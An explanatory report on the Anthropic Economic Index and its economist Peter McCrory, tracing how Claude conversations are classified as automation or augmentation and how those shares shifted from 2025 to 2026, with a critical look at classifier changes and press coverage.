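# Peter McCrory and the Anthropic Economic Index on automation and augmentation in AI use, 2025 to 2026

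## How the Anthropic Economic Index tells automation from augmentation

In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on how people use its Claude models. For each edition, the company's researchers take a large sample of conversations with Claude, work out which occupational tasks they resemble, and sort them by how the user and the model divided the work. This sorting bears on whether people hand work over to AI or work alongside it as they use it more. The Index counts handing a task over to Claude as automation and working on it together with Claude as augmentation.

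Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, has a background in macroeconomics and labour-market data. His CV lists a degree in economics and philosophy from Covenant College (2012), two years as a research associate at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a doctorate in economics from the University of California, Berkeley (2021), and a post as US economist at J.P. Morgan. He moved to LinkedIn in 2022 and, according to his own biography, became a staff research economist at its Economic Graph Research Institute. On 17 June 2026 he appeared on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast as Anthropic's head of economics and said he had joined "just a year ago". The Transcript Desk published the conversation as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. His title was chief economist by September 2026, when The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist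 Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) covered a forum where he spoke.

McCrory joined Anthropic in the middle of 2025 and did not design the measure. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it that February, and he is not among the paper's fifteen authors. Two more releases came out before he joined, in March and April 2025. His name first appears on the September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which kept the original categories. Alex Tamkin, who had led the design of the method, was also a lead author of that edition.

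### From conversation to label

The February 2025 figures on automation come from one million conversations held between 16 and 23 December 2024 on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Handa and colleagues left out business customers. Later editions use similar samples but cover more sources. For the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) drew a random million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans and added a million records from the first-party API, the programming interface that businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software.

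The researchers use a tool called Clio, in which Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers set questions about it. The researchers see only grouped results and do not read the conversations. The first study included a task only if it appeared in at least fifteen conversations from at least five accounts. This threshold protects privacy and reduces noise, but it also excludes rare uses of Claude.

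A small Claude model then screened the sample for conversations that could involve an occupational task. The researchers matched those conversations with tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of nearly 20,000 task statements, each tied to one or more occupations. Because the full list was too long for a single prompt, they had Claude arrange it into a tree with 12 broad branches at the top, 474 in the middle and the original tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude picked the best top branch, then the best middle branch beneath it, then the best task. People who checked 150 of these assignments accepted 95.3% at the top level and 86% at the bottom.

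The match describes the work in the conversation, not who asked for it. For example, a conversation in which someone plans their own diet is matched to the tasks of dietitians.

The automation and augmentation labels come from a separate step, in which a classifier reads the conversation again and picks one of five collaboration modes. The classifier is a Claude model prompted to choose a mode based on how the person structures their requests. If a conversation contains several patterns, it picks the most frequent one, and if none is clear, it can answer "None". Human raters reviewed 150 of these choices and agreed with 90.7% of them. The 150 conversations were ones on which users had sent feedback to Anthropic, because the company's privacy policy lets its researchers read those, and people who send feedback may not be typical. Since each conversation has both a task label and a mode label,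 the researchers can break down any task or occupation by mode.

### The five modes

Anthropic (2025) published the share of each mode in its launch post for the Index. The example requests below follow those in the February paper.

| Mode | Group | What the user does | Example request | Share, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the task, with minimal back-and-forth | Put this technical documentation into Markdown | 27.8% |
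| Feedback loop | Automation | Delegates the task and reports back what happened | Fix this Python script (and later: it now gives a different error) | 14.8% |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Draft a marketing strategy (and later: add some concrete metrics) | 31.3% |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Explain how neural networks work | 23.3% |
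| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Check the logic of this database query | 2.8% |

If a user pastes in a paragraph, asks for a translation, and leaves once Claude returns it, the conversation is directive. Another user might ask for a cover letter, then a warmer opening, and then more about a previous job. This counts as task iteration because the user keeps shaping the result.

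Conversations of the same length can fall into different categories, depending on what the person contributes. A programmer who pastes in one error message after another may take as many turns as the applicant with the cover letter, yet the classifier should put the programmer's conversation under feedback loop, and so under automation. The programmer mostly relays what the computer reported, while the applicant judges the draft and asks for changes. Real conversations mix the two, as when a programmer pastes in an error message and also asks for simpler code.

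The same O*NET task can count as automation or augmentation, depending on who produced the first version. In the February data, nearly all of the validation conversations were about translation, with people asking Claude to check a translation they already had.

### Automation and AI autonomy

The January 2026 edition introduced a separate measure, AI autonomy, which rates from 1 to 5 how much decision-making the user leaves to the model. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. This directive use is high in automation because the user delegates the whole task and expects a finished result, but low in autonomy because the source text and chosen language leave Claude little to decide. A collaborative conversation could also be high in autonomy, for example if someone planned a novel with Claude and repeatedly asked it to choose the plot.

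The two measures also differ in aggregate. Requests through the first-party API are far more automated than conversations on Claude.ai, but Claude.ai users give the model more autonomy on average. In many business requests, a program probably sends Claude a narrow job and collects the answer, which is closer to the French paragraph than to an open-ended assignment.

Earlier editions used the word "autonomy" more loosely. When directive conversations reached 39% of the sample in August 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that users were "entrusting Claude with more autonomy", although the Index did not yet rate autonomy. The figure showed only that people were handing over more whole tasks, and it counted a one-line translation the same as a request to build an entire website.

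### The baseline of early 2025

The February 2025 paper put augmentation at 57% of conversations and automation at 43%. Later editions give the same baseline as 56% and 41%, and they date it to January 2025 although the conversations are from December. Both pairs describe the same behaviour, but some conversations fit none of the five modes, as Appel and colleagues note, and the later figures keep them in the total. If 3% of conversations have no mode, the original shares shrink to just under 56% and just over 41%, which is consistent with the later figures. The restated pair is the better baseline for comparing editions.

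In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) repeated the analysis on a million conversations from the eleven days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Augmentation was still at 57%. Learning, one form of augmentation, had risen from about 23% to about 28% of conversations. That rise is harder to interpret than the stable total because Anthropic no longer screened out conversations without an occupational task and now used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the classifier. The company found that both ways of filtering gave similar results overall, but a sample with more casual questions could well contain more requests for explanations.

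The March release also broke the modes down by occupation. Copywriters' and editors' tasks had the most task iteration, at around 58% for copywriters, while translators' and interpreters' tasks were among the most directive. Community and social service tasks, which include guidance counselling, were close to 75% augmentation. Computing tasks were closer to an even split, and automation did not dominate in any broad occupational category.

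The findings above all concern the chat product, Claude.ai. In April 2025 Anthropic (2025) compared it with Claude Code, a coding agent that can carry out chains of programming steps with various digital tools. The study covered 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April, half from each product. Automation made up 79% of conversations on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai. Directive use made up 43.8% on Claude Code and 27.5% on Claude.ai, and feedback loops made up 35.8% and 21.3% respectively.

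For broadly the same kind of work, the automation share differed by 30 percentage points between the products. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to use Claude Code, which was new and attracted early adopters. Even so, an automation share for "Claude" depends heavily on which products are in the sample, and the February and March samples contained only Claude.ai.

The coding study also exposed a weakness in the grouping. Anthropic acknowledged that a feedback loop differs from traditional automation because a person still has to supervise and respond, and it expected to need to extend the framework for agents. If feedback loops counted as collaboration, automation on Claude Code would drop from 79% to about 44%, and the gap between the two products would shrink from 30 points to 16. The choice affects coding most. Within Claude.ai, software conversations had a feedback-loop share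 about 18 points higher than other conversations and a directive share about 11 points lower.

### Limits of conversation data

The unit in all these figures is the conversation. A person who opens twenty short chats in a day counts twenty times as much as a person who opens one, and neither represents a job. Handa and colleagues checked whether counting accounts instead of conversations changed the mix of occupations and found little difference, but that check did not cover the split between automation and augmentation.

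The data also covers only Claude users. Anthropic markets Claude as a strong coding model, so programming probably makes up a larger share of the sample than of AI use in general, and Anthropic does not present the data as representative. Even after screening for occupational tasks, 23% of the conversations in the February sample were not about work. A request for writing advice could concern an office memo or a novel that someone is writing as a hobby.

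The classifier also adds some uncertainty. Appel and colleagues ran two Claude models over the same conversations from August 2025, and automation came to 45% with one and 49% with the other. If two editions used different classifiers, a shift of a few points between them could therefore come from the change of model, unless the researchers rerun the data to rule that out, as they did in this case.

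A more serious difficulty is that a chat does not show what happened to anyone's work. Handa and colleagues took their two terms from labour economics, where automation means that technology substitutes for human labour and augmentation means that technology complements it. They could observe only the style of a conversation, which is a rough proxy for either. A user may ask for a complete memo, which counts as directive, and then spend an hour rewriting it outside the chat. Handa and colleagues therefore thought the true share of augmentation might be higher than 57%.

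Conversely, AI use classed as augmentation can still displace a worker. If a manager works through ten drafts of an advertisement with Claude, the data show augmentation. If that manager used to pay a copywriter for the same work, the copywriter has lost a commission, but nothing in the conversation records the loss. The modes describe how the user works with Claude, and the displaced worker may be someone else. Anthropic began collecting another kind of evidence in April 2026, when it launched a survey that asks people how they think AI is changing their work (Anthropic, 2026).

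## The September 2025 report: delegation overtakes collaboration

In March 2025 augmentation still led automation on Claude.ai by a clear margin, but by August that lead had disappeared. For the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans between 4 and 11 August and found that 39% were directive, up from 27% in the first sample eight months earlier. Most of the increase was matched by declines in task iteration and learning.

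Automation as a whole reached 49.1% and exceeded augmentation, at 47%, for the first time, according to Anthropic's summary of the report. About 4% of conversations fitted neither group. Automation rose from 41% to 49%, a smaller increase than that of directive use, because feedback loops, in which people come back to report an error, became rarer. Subtracting the directive share from the automation total puts feedback loops at about 14% of conversations in the first sample and about 10% in August.

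Coding tasks changed in a similar way. Creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of all conversations, while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Computing tasks as a whole stayed at about 37% of the sample, so the change was in the mix of coding tasks. Appel and colleagues suggest that the models had become more reliable, so users spent less time fixing code and more time building things in a single exchange.

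The coding categories are rough, though. One O*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", accounts for 3.4 of the 4.5 points of growth in code creation, but it also covers changes to old code. Of two near-identical debugging tasks about correcting errors in existing software, one rose from 2.5% to 3.8% while the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. That looks more like inconsistent classification between duplicates than a change in what programmers do. The overall direction is plausible, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

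### Two explanations and what they imply for workers

Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in directive use. One is that the models improved, so the first answer was more often good enough and users had less reason to ask for corrections. The other is learning-by-doing, meaning that people got better at using the models through practice and became more confident about delegating complete tasks.

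Suppose someone used to write reports with Claude section by section and now asks for the whole report at once. The newer model may be the first that can write a decent one, or the older model could have done it too and the user has only now learned to put the audience, length and source material in the first message. The August conversation would look the same in both cases.

According to the report, the two explanations have very different consequences for workers. If better models widen the set of tasks AI can automate, the people who perform those tasks face a greater risk of displacement. If the rise reflects learning-by-doing, the workers who adapt best to working with AI are likely to see more demand and higher wages, while those who adapt less easily may still face disruption. For the second case, Appel and colleagues cite an idea in economics they trace to Nelson and Phelps (1966),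 that education is valuable partly because it helps people adjust to new technology.

They also credit the economist Anton Korinek with an observation that complicates this case. In the past, skilled workers figured out how to apply a new technology in new settings, but AI might do some of that work itself, which would speed up its spread. It could also reduce the premium that adaptable workers earn, although the report does not make that claim.

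The two cases overlap. Learning-by-doing can also displace people, if those who learn to delegate stop paying others for the work. Better models also give users good reason to be more confident. Anthropic combines the two explanations in its summary, where it suggests that users are becoming more confident in AI, possibly because its capabilities have improved.

The data could not separate the explanations because models and users had both changed over the same months. The report compares snapshots of anonymised conversations and does not follow the same people from one to the next. A better test would compare new and experienced users of the same model, or the same users before and after a new release. A later edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), returned to the role of experience.

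In a Bloomberg article that also ran as Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025), McCrory likewise said it was unclear whether the cause was "new model capabilities" that allow more things to be automated or people "becoming more willing to delegate certain tasks to Claude". He called the question an important area for future research.

Appel and colleagues' third possible explanation is that the people using Claude had changed. New users who delegated more than existing ones would raise the average even if no individual behaved differently. The September edition was the first to break usage down by country, which they expected to help with this problem in later comparisons. They had no country figures for the earlier samples, so the breakdown could not help explain the rise they had just reported.

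### How much of the rise came from the classifier

Anthropic had also changed the Claude model that sorts the conversations, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the March release to Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data. When Appel and colleagues reran the August conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, automation came to 45% instead of 49%.

In the March release, Anthropic explained that it had used Claude 3.7 Sonnet wherever its analysis of the first sample had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The series has therefore used three models as classifiers.

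| Sample | Classifier | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably close to 41% |
| August 2025, rerun | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% |
| August 2025, as published | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% |

The published rise in automation is eight points, but about half of it could come from the change of classifier from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4. The rerun does not allow an exact comparison with December 2024, because nobody reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that first sample. March is a better starting point because the same model classified the March conversations and the August rerun. Anthropic described the balance in March as essentially unchanged, which puts automation near 41% that month and the rise by August at about four points.

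The rerun also casts doubt on the claim that automation had overtaken augmentation. With automation at 45%, augmentation would still have been ahead unless more than a tenth of conversations had no mode, and only about 4% had none in the published August data. Appel and colleagues report that directive use still rose significantly under the older classifier, but they do not give the figure. The evidence is therefore stronger for a move towards delegation than for the jump from 27% to 39% or for automation overtaking augmentation.

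The report also checked whether directive use had risen simply because people brought different tasks to Claude. Educational tasks, for example, had grown from 9% to nearly 13% of the sample, while business and financial tasks had halved to 3%. But directive use rose across a wide range of occupational categories, so growth in a few highly automated fields cannot explain the shift. This check can still miss changes within a category. If programmers debug less and build more, computing conversations will become more directive even if people handle each kind of job as before.

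### Business use through the API

The September edition was also the first to cover business use through the first-party API. Appel and colleagues sampled a million transcripts from August 2025, drawn from customers who accounted for roughly half of the API's traffic. Automation, most of it directive, made up 77% of these transcripts, and augmentation made up 12%.

Much of this difference from the chat product is to be expected. A company might write a program that sends Claude every incoming invoice and stores the extracted totals in a database, with no person present to discuss a draft. Appel and colleagues attribute the 77% to the programmatic nature of the API.

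The format of the data pushes the figure in the same direction. Each record is a single prompt and its response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. In the January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues explained that API requests arrive with no link to earlier exchanges. Yet the classifier can recognise some of the modes only from a back-and-forth exchange. In the classifier prompt that Handa and colleagues published with the first study, task iteration and feedback loops both involve "iterative dialogue", while directive use involves minimal interaction.

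An employee might use a marketing tool to revise an advertisement six times with Claude. On Claude.ai, this would be one conversation and would count as task iteration. In the API sample, the fourth revision might appear alone as an instruction to shorten a piece of text, which looks directive. A feedback loop split up this way would also look directive, but the total would not change because both modes count as automation. Only the lost task iteration inflates the 77%, and the report does not estimate how much was lost. Requests for an explanation or a check are easier to recognise from one exchange, so the format is less likely to explain their low share.

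The contrast is sharper when Appel and colleagues compare tasks instead of transcripts. Automation was the more common pattern in 97% of tasks on the API and in 47% on Claude.ai. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers entered zero for a mode's share when too few records fell into it to meet the privacy threshold. Only 12% of API transcripts were collaborative, and they were spread across three modes and many hundreds of tasks, so those modes would often have fallen below the threshold.

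### Embedded automation and tacit knowledge

Appel and colleagues expect automation of this kind to matter more for the economy than delegation in a chat window. They argue that technologies become transformative once they are part of systems that people can benefit from without special skills. An employee who receives invoices already sorted, for example, does not need to know how to prompt a model. The researchers therefore think system-level automation is likely to bring larger productivity gains and to change the labour market more, by fully automating some tasks, making others more important and creating new kinds of work. It could also displace workers whose roles are most exposed.

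The report also describes a limit on what companies can easily hand over. Refactoring software requires knowledge of the surrounding code, which is usually in one place where Claude can read it. A sales strategy for an important client may depend on things that only the account manager and a few colleagues know. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and a model cannot use it until someone writes it down.

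To study how much context different tasks need, the researchers compared the average lengths of the input and Claude's output for each task. Across tasks, a 1% longer input was associated with an output only 0.38% longer. At that rate, a task with twice the average output of another would have about six times the average input. API customers pay for every token (a small unit of text that models read and write), so they have a reason to send no more than the task requires. Appel and colleagues treat output length as a rough measure of complexity and take long inputs as a sign that complex work needs a lot of context.

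They conclude from this that people with tacit knowledge of a business may become more valuable as AI spreads, because they can supply what the model lacks. Demand and wages for experienced workers could then rise while entry-level workers face worse prospects. This division would differ from the earlier one between people who adapt well to AI and people who do not, since a recent graduate may be very good at delegating to Claude and still know little about how the company works.

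The evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Prompt length roughly indicates how much information a task needs, but not who holds that information or what they earn. Appel and colleagues also note that some models perform worse with very long inputs, which could produce part of the pattern. And if companies follow the report's advice to gather scattered information and make it usable, the people who carried it in their heads may lose some of their advantage.

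### Less automation where people use Claude more

Appel and colleagues found that countries that use Claude more tend to automate less. This is the opposite of what one might expect if people delegate more as they become familiar with AI.

The September 2025 report measured adoption with the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7, the United States 3.62 and India 0.27.

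Countries also use Claude for different tasks, so comparing their automation shares directly could mislead. Coding, for example, made up over half of use in India but about a third worldwide. The researchers calculated the automation share each country would have if its users automated each task as often as users worldwide did. They used this expected share to remove the effect of task mix from both the automation shares and the usage index, then compared what remained. Each additional point on the index was associated with about three percentage points less automation. This implies that a country scoring 4 would have an automation share about nine points lower than a country scoring 1 with the same mix of tasks.

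The chart in the full report supports a reduction of three points in automation for each whole point on the index. Anthropic's summary instead gives the result as a 3% reduction in automation for every 1% increase in use per person, which would be a far stronger effect.

The report does not establish why automation is more common in countries where fewer people use Claude. It suggests that early adopters in any country may tend to automate more, and it also mentions cultural and economic factors. Early adopters make up most of the users where few people use Claude. As use spreads, newcomers who want to talk through an essay or understand a medical letter would move the average towards augmentation.

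That guess is in tension with the report's main finding. Claude's user base broadened between December and August, so if later arrivals automate less, the automation share should have fallen, but it rose. Better models could have outweighed the effect of the newcomers, or existing users could have learned to delegate faster than new ones arrived. The growth may also have come largely from countries with low use per person, where automation is more common, in which case the change in users could explain the rise.

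The country result does not refute learning-by-doing either, because use per person measures how widely and how often a population uses Claude, not how experienced individual users are. A country with low use per person may have a small group of very experienced programmers. But the result makes it harder to argue that every country shifts towards automation as AI becomes more common.

### How the press read the figures

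The business figure drew most of the attention. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". Shibu (2025) wrote in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers* that 77% of businesses used Claude to automate tasks and only 12% used it to enhance work. Rogelberg (2025), in Fortune's *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z’s worst fears about AI*, also presented a share of transcripts as a share of businesses.

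The 77% is a share of transcripts, so one company that sends Claude a million invoices can outweigh hundreds of companies that use it occasionally. The same company may also automate its invoices and collaborate on its marketing. The report does not give the share of companies that mainly automate, which could be higher or lower than 77%. The figure excludes chatbot conversations, which were split almost evenly between automation and augmentation. The automation total also includes feedback loops, so "full task delegation" is too narrow a description of it.

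Other journalists were more careful. The Bloomberg story, carried by Bloomberg Government as *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), referred to 77% of "companies' usage". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic’s Claude has the edge*, gave the API figure next to the roughly 50% on Claude.ai and compared it with a ChatGPT study that OpenAI released at the same time. In that study, people who used ChatGPT for work seemed to gain most from using it as an adviser or research assistant, which suggests that heavy automation is not typical of every AI product.

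Shibu quoted the warning that automation might displace workers but left out the next passage, where Appel and colleagues call the implications "not entirely clear" and discuss tacit knowledge. Semafor's short item also left it out. Neither mentioned that the API data consisted of single exchanges, or that fewer than one in ten US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in the Census Bureau survey the report cites. Shibu did report that McCrory was uncertain about the cause. Anthropic had to some extent encouraged the more dramatic reading by suggesting in its own summary that "major labor market implications could be on the horizon".

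McCrory's comments to Fortune were milder. He told Rogelberg that businesses were working out how to build the "embedded infrastructure" that would make them more productive. He said some effects on the labour market were likely, but that the report was not meant to draw conclusions about them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, and Bloomberg asked whether the new data supported that prediction. Sarah Heck, the company's head of external affairs, replied, "We don't know. This data shows something new is happening."

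## The reports of January, March and June 2026: the rise partly reverses

By November 2025 directive use on Claude.ai had fallen back to 32% of conversations, from 39% in August. Automation as a whole had dropped four points to 45%, while augmentation had risen five points to 52% and was again more common. The November figures come from conversations sampled from 13 to 20 November for the January 2026 report, whose lead authors were Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory.

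Automation remained higher than in the first sample, so the authors thought the underlying trend was still towards more automation and that the August spike "overstated how quickly it was materializing".

The March 2026 edition used conversations from 5 to 12 February. McCrory was again a lead author, this time with Massenkoff and Eva Lyubich. Anthropic reported a further slight rise in augmentation. Two accounts of the edition, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) and PPC Land's *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, put augmentation at 53%. The Business Data Solutions account also puts automation at 44%.

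| Sample | Directive | Feedback loop | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (dated January 2025 in the reports) | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | About 32% | About 12% | 44% | 53% |

In the first three rows, the feedback-loop share is automation minus directive use. For February, Business Data Solutions lists feedback loops at about 12% for both newer and longer-standing users, which leaves about 32% for directive use.

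Directive use has varied more than automation as a whole because feedback loops have moved the opposite way. Between August and November, directive use fell by seven points, but feedback loops recovered by three, so automation fell by only four.

The recovery in feedback loops is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reliable models had left users with fewer errors to report. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, between the two samples. Computing tasks, where feedback loops are most common, had also shrunk to 34% of conversations. Both changes should have made feedback loops even rarer.

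### New features and a new classifier

Appel and colleagues suggest that new features in Claude.ai may have encouraged collaboration. It had gained file creation, memory across conversations, and Skills, which let users customise Claude for particular workflows. Someone who receives a finished slide deck, for instance, may be more likely to ask for changes than someone who receives an outline in the chat.

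The features were released at about the right time to explain the change, but the January edition does not compare people who used them with people who did not. They could also have had the opposite effect, because the first draft may need no follow-up if a Skill contains a company's report template and Claude remembers how the user likes things done.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* provides some indirect evidence that users give more guidance about the work, but evaluate the results less, when Claude produces documents, code or similar outputs. The extra guidance fits the product explanation, but the weaker evaluation does not. Such outputs appeared in only 12.3% of the conversations in that sample. If the share was similar in November, file creation alone could explain the five-point rise only if about two-fifths of those conversations had switched to augmentation.

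The change of classifier is another possible cause. Appel and colleagues sorted the November conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4. Anthropic says in a footnote that different models can sort conversations differently, but calls the effects modest and mentions no rerun with the older model. But the earlier rerun of the August conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lowered their automation share by four points, to the same level as the November figure.

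People's behaviour may therefore have changed very little in those three months, and Sonnet 4 may have been more likely than the other models to label a conversation as automation. The drop in directive use is larger and so harder to explain this way, but Anthropic has not published how much the directive share depends on which model classifies the conversations.

Appel and colleagues found the shift towards augmentation, mostly through more task iteration, across a broad range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to be the cause. A change in the classifier could still be the cause, because a model that distinguished directive use from task iteration slightly differently would shift the results in every category at once. The sample may also have changed, since the September edition did not list the Max plan among its sources.

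The claim about the underlying trend has the same problem. Automation in November was four points above the first sample, and Anthropic had changed the classifier three times in between. The rise could be real, but it is no larger than the one classifier effect Anthropic has measured.

### Experienced users delegate less in chat

The March edition was the first to compare users by how long they had been on Claude. Anthropic called users high-tenure if they had signed up at least six months before the sample, and low-tenure otherwise. If practice makes people more willing to hand over whole tasks, the high-tenure group should have had more directive conversations.

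Experienced (high-tenure) users worked with Claude more interactively than newer users. According to the figures in Business Data Solutions, 29.4% of their conversations were directive, against 38.1% for newer users. Task iteration was more common among experienced users (28.2% against 24.5%), as were learning and validation. When the modes are added together, automation accounts for about 50% of newer users' conversations and just under 42% of experienced users'. AI autonomy, or how much users left Claude to decide, was nearly identical in the two groups, at 3.42 and 3.40 on the five-point scale.

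A Claude model judged 73.1% of longer-standing users' conversations successful, compared with 66.7% for newer users. Anthropic describes this gap of 6.4 percentage points as a 10% higher success rate, which is the relative difference.

To check whether experienced users simply brought easier tasks, the researchers ran a series of regressions on individual conversations:

- With no controls, high tenure was associated with a success rate about 5 points higher.
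- Within the same narrowly defined task, the difference was about 3 points. This version compares, for example, new and experienced users who both asked for a financial valuation of a specific company.
- With further controls for the model, the type of use (work, personal or coursework) and the country, it was about 4 points.

Anthropic writes that the pattern "pushes back against a hypothesis" from its own earlier work, where it had suggested that practised, sophisticated users might automate more than others. The September report used learning-by-doing to explain why people delegated more, whereas the March report uses it to explain why people who delegate less get better results. The two explanations make opposite predictions about how much a practised user delegates in a chat.

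McCrory seems to favour the learning explanation. PPC Land attributes a LinkedIn comment to him which says that someone who starts by treating Claude like a search bar "gets very different results six months later". The March edition is more cautious and gives two other possible causes.

The difference between newer and experienced users may partly be a cohort effect, because people who signed up early may already have been more technical rather than learning their habits on Claude. The regressions address part of this problem, but only for success. The 8.7-point gap in directive use is a difference between two averages, not adjusted for task. Newer users asked more often for haikus, sports scores and party food, while experienced users were more often revising manuscripts or raising money for a start-up. A haiku rarely needs revising, so the difference in tasks probably explains some of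 the gap.

The other is survivorship, because anyone who signed up a year earlier and then gave up on Claude is missing from the data. Suppose that many early users handed over whole tasks, were disappointed and left, while those who refined their requests stayed. The remaining group would delegate less and succeed more, even if no one had changed their habits. Anthropic expects to separate these effects more cleanly from learning as it collects more data. The most direct way would be to follow the same people from their first week.

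The success measure is also hard to interpret because Claude judges the outcome from the transcript. A longer exchange gives the user more chances to correct a mistake, and it may also contain clearer signs that the user was satisfied. In January, Appel and colleagues suggested that back-and-forth might help explain why conversations on Claude.ai succeeded more often than API requests, at 67% against 49%. Experienced users may therefore succeed more often partly because they iterate more, though that would still be a useful habit to have learned.

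Experienced users may also delegate more outside the chat product. The comparison appears to cover only chat, since its shares of personal use (40% and 44%) lie on either side of the Claude.ai average of 42%. A programmer who has used Claude for a year might give whole features to Claude Code and open a chat only to discuss a design. In the chat data, that person would look like someone who prefers to collaborate.

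Evidence on how experienced people use Claude Code is mixed. According to figure captions from a study of Claude Code, reposted by MarketNews, experienced users interrupt Claude more often. Interruptions suggest close supervision, but they do not show how much work users had handed over before interrupting.

The March result is therefore evidence against the claim that experience leads people to delegate more within a chat. It does not show whether experienced people delegate more across all the products they use.

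### Coding moves out of the chat

By then, programmers had been moving work away from Claude.ai for some time. Computing tasks fell from 40% of its conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026 their share fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The company says coding is moving from collaborative use in the chat to more automated workflows on the API, where its sample includes Claude Code.

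This migration can lower the automation share on Claude.ai while raising it overall. Suppose a team brings 100 jobs to Claude.ai and automates 49 of them. It then moves 20 coding jobs to Claude Code. It had automated 12 of those 20 on Claude.ai, but it automates 16 in Claude Code. Claude.ai now has 37 automated jobs out of 80, so its automation share drops from 49% to 46%. Across both products, the number of automated jobs rises from 49 to 53.

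The real effect on the chat average was probably smaller than in this example. The April 2025 coding study suggests that coding conversations on Claude.ai were not much more automated than conversations in general, so a fall of a few percentage points in ordinary coding's share would barely change the average. The effect would be larger if programmers first moved the jobs that were easiest to delegate, but the published shares do not show whether they did. The move back towards collaboration also appeared in many occupations outside computing, so the loss of coding explains at most part of it.

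### The fall in API automation

Anthropic reports that API automation had "decreased sharply" by February. In November, about three-quarters of API records were automated and 64% were directive. If automated coding was moving to the API, automation there should have stayed high or risen. Anthropic shows the drop in an appendix chart but does not explain it in the main text.

Claude Code is probably a large part of the reason. Anthropic notes that the API sample includes Claude Code, which had grown to a large share of the traffic and splits each job into many small calls. If a programmer asks for a password-reset page, the agent might search the project, open several files, edit them, run the tests, read an error message and try again. The API may record dozens of requests for that one instruction, and the classifier labels each request separately.

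Many of those requests would be hard to sort. A call that opens a file is not obviously directive use, learning or any other category on the list. A call that contains a failed test might look like a feedback loop, although the computer, not a person, reported the error. The more work an agent does on its own, the more of these requests enter the sample.

The March edition contains a hint that this happened. Anthropic says augmentation on the API increased only slightly. If automation fell sharply over the same period, the share of records that fit none of the five modes must have grown. That share was already about 11% in August 2025. PPC Land likewise attributes the fall in automation to a change in how workflows are classified, though it cites no evidence.

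Some kinds of business automation were clearly growing. Sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API records between November and February, as did trading and market monitoring. The researchers had searched for tasks that had doubled, so these examples don't show whether automation rose or fell overall. But they make it unlikely that businesses were abandoning automation in general. The fall in the API figure owes more to the difficulty of counting an agent's work one call at a time.

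### Comparing products in the June 2026 edition

Anthropic changed its method in the June 2026 report. It wrote that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because more sessions now consisted of long tasks carried out by agents. It replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier that identifies what each conversation produced, such as a report, a translation or an app. It also began to report chat together with Cowork, a product that brings Claude Code's agent methods to non-programmers.

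The new classifier makes it possible to compare how people produce the same thing in different products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session that produces one. Anthropic says the requests are similar.

The main measure in the June comparison is AI autonomy. Across all conversations, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork on the five-point scale, and higher for 26 of 31 types of output. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they did the same tasks. The rest came from differences in what people made, since building an app leaves more decisions to Claude than translating a letter.

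The gap of 0.37 points between products is large for this measure. Average autonomy on Claude.ai had changed by only about 0.02 points between November and February, and the gap between new and experienced users was just as small.

The model is part of the reason, but Anthropic concludes that the product likely matters more. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time of the March edition, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations with Sonnet alone, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

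The users may also differ. Someone who writes blog posts in Claude Code may already have a folder of notes, earlier posts and style instructions that the agent can read, so one prompt is enough. A typical chat user who switched to Claude Code might still need several rounds. The comparison shows that delegation is more common in Claude Code, but not how much of the difference comes from the product and how much from the habits of the people who choose it.

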